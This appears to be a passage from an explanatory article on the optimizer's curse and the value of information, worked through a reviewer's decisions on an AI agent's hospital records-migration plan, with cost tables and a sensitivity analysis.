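If ten plans would each save the hospital £100,000 and the estimates have a standard deviation of £40,000, the plan with the highest estimate will appear to save about £162,000 on average.

The overstatement shrinks when the plans' true values differ, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In their 2007 correction, three plans whose true values lie one standard deviation apart still give an average overstatement of 0.54, instead of the 0.22 in the original paper. The overstatement is also smaller when the estimates share errors. If every estimate relies on the same wrong guess about telephone calls, that guess doesn't favour any plan.

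As *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, points out, the curse is an over-optimistic estimate and not necessarily a bad choice. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the top plan is still the best bet. The choice can go wrong when some are much less certain than others. Smith and Winkler's correction moves each estimate towards the average for plans of that kind:

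corrected value = α × estimate + (1 − α) × average

α = s² / (s² + e²)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the true values, and *e* is the standard deviation of the error in this estimate. Suppose similar plans save £100,000 on average, with *s* = £40,000.

| Plan | Estimated saving | *e* | α | Corrected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on a copy | £150,000 | £20,000 | 0.8 | £140,000 |
| New and untested | £180,000 | £80,000 | 0.2 | £116,000 |

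The correction reverses the order. In this form it assumes normal distributions, independent errors, and correct figures for the average, *s* and *e*. One reader of *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explanation of the method, objected that it isn't obvious where the starting assumptions should come from. A record of similar projects helps, but few hospitals have a good one. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) shows that the bias remains if those assumptions are wrong, and describes the alternative of choosing a plan with one set of estimates and then making a fresh estimate of that plan.

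Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better. The final scores were 13 to 20 percentage points too high with 16 test questions, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 new questions removed the average bias in the reported improvement, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. An agent that revises a migration plan until it passes a rehearsal selects its final version in much the same way, so that version needs a run on new records.

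New records can't correct a faulty simulator. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case where a model fits past data well but is wrong about the option it ranks highest. None of the predicted benefit is real in that case, even when one dataset is used to choose the option and another to estimate its benefit.

### When another test is worth its cost

The value of a test is the expected loss from the best decision without it, minus the expected loss from the best decision with it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to papers from 1956 and 1966. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI agents, which weigh the benefit of asking a question against the burden on the user. The quasi-option value of delaying an irreversible step is based on the same idea.

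Suppose the reviewer must decide whether to move all 400,000 patients to the new system, and there is a 2.5% chance of a serious flaw. A false approval costs £2 million and a false rejection £20,000, as before. On average, approving would cost £50,000 and refusing £19,500, so without more information the reviewer should refuse. No test can be worth more than £19,500, because even a perfect one could only remove that cost.

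The first clinic could serve as the test. Suppose it would reveal 80% of the remaining flaws and raise a false alarm for 5% of sound plans. The average cost of a wrong decision would then be:

- false approvals: 0.025 × 0.20 × £2,000,000 = £10,000
- false rejections: 0.975 × 0.05 × £20,000 = £975

The total is £10,975, so the test is worth £8,525. If it takes £3,000 of staff time and four weeks of delay at £1,000 a week, it costs £7,000. A flaw would also affect 1,000 patients during the test, which adds about £125 to the cost if harm is proportional to the number of patients. The test is worth running, but with a six-week delay it would cost more than it is worth.

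If the test at the clinic would reveal only half of the flaws, a plan that passed would still have a 1.3% chance of a flaw. The reviewer would refuse the plan whatever the result, so the test would have no value. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) applies this principle to questions that agents ask people. It values a hidden fact by the loss that not knowing it could cause, and includes as controls some facts that wouldn't change the plan.

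### The decision on the hospital's plan

The reviewer can now decide on each step:

| Step | Decision | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Export and import the records | Approve | Named staff protect the copy, and a program compares every record |
| Switch the website | Test first | By the end of week 4, no more than 10 of the first clinic's 1,000 patients report a missing or incorrect appointment, and no more than 3% have double bookings |
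| Text every patient a link | Refuse as written | The agent may submit a version without a link, in batches that the telephone supervisor approves |
| Cancel the licence | Test first | The saved records open without the old software, and the supplier has agreed a price for later access |
| Delete the old database | Postpone for a year | A named person compares the records and tests the backup before deletion |

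All the probabilities and losses behind these decisions are invented. Suppose the import has a 10% chance of a fault that would cost £15,000 to fix before any patient uses the new system, and that refusing a fault-free import would cost £20,000. The expected cost of approval is 0.1 × £15,000 = £1,500, and the expected cost of refusal is 0.9 × £20,000 = £18,000. Refusal would have the lower expected cost only if the probability of a fault were above about 57%.

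For the text, the wargame's figures were 500 victims in each batch of 100,000 if a scammer copies a message with a link, and 50 if he copies one without. Suppose that each victim loses £300, that each online booking saves the hospital £1.50, and that the chance of a copy is 20%. Over four batches, the link saves the hospital £72,000 if nobody copies the text. If somebody does, the link costs the hospital £6,000 and adds £540,000 to patients' losses. On average, then, it saves the hospital about £56,000 and adds £108,000 to patients' losses. If a pound lost by a patient counts the same as a pound saved by the hospital, the link's benefits exceed its costs only when the chance of a copy is below about 12%. The reviewer may reasonably refuse to count them the same.

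If the tests succeed and the hospital gives notice on the licence in week 20, the notice period also covers the 12 weeks of possible delay.

Deleting the database now would save £1,000 more than deleting it later, but would cost the hospital £100,000 if it later needed the records. Waiting is better if the chance of needing them is above about 1.1%, and the reviewer assumed 5%.

The decision to test the website switch depends on more assumptions. The table changes one at a time:

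| Assumption | Chance of a flaw before the test | Value of the test | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.5% | £8,500 | Test |
| The three earlier checks miss flaws independently | 0.2% | £2,200 | Switch without the test |
| Only 5% of such plans have a serious flaw to begin with | 0.5% | £7,500 | Test, though it barely pays |
| A false approval costs £500,000 | 2.5% | £9,000 | Test |
| The clinic reveals only half of the flaws | 2.5% | £0 | Refuse, or find a better test |

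The decision stays the same even if a false approval would cost only a quarter of the estimated £2 million, but it changes if the reviewer assumes that the earlier checks are independent. The reviewer should therefore use any spare time to plant faults and see which ones all three checks miss, rather than to refine the £2 million estimate.
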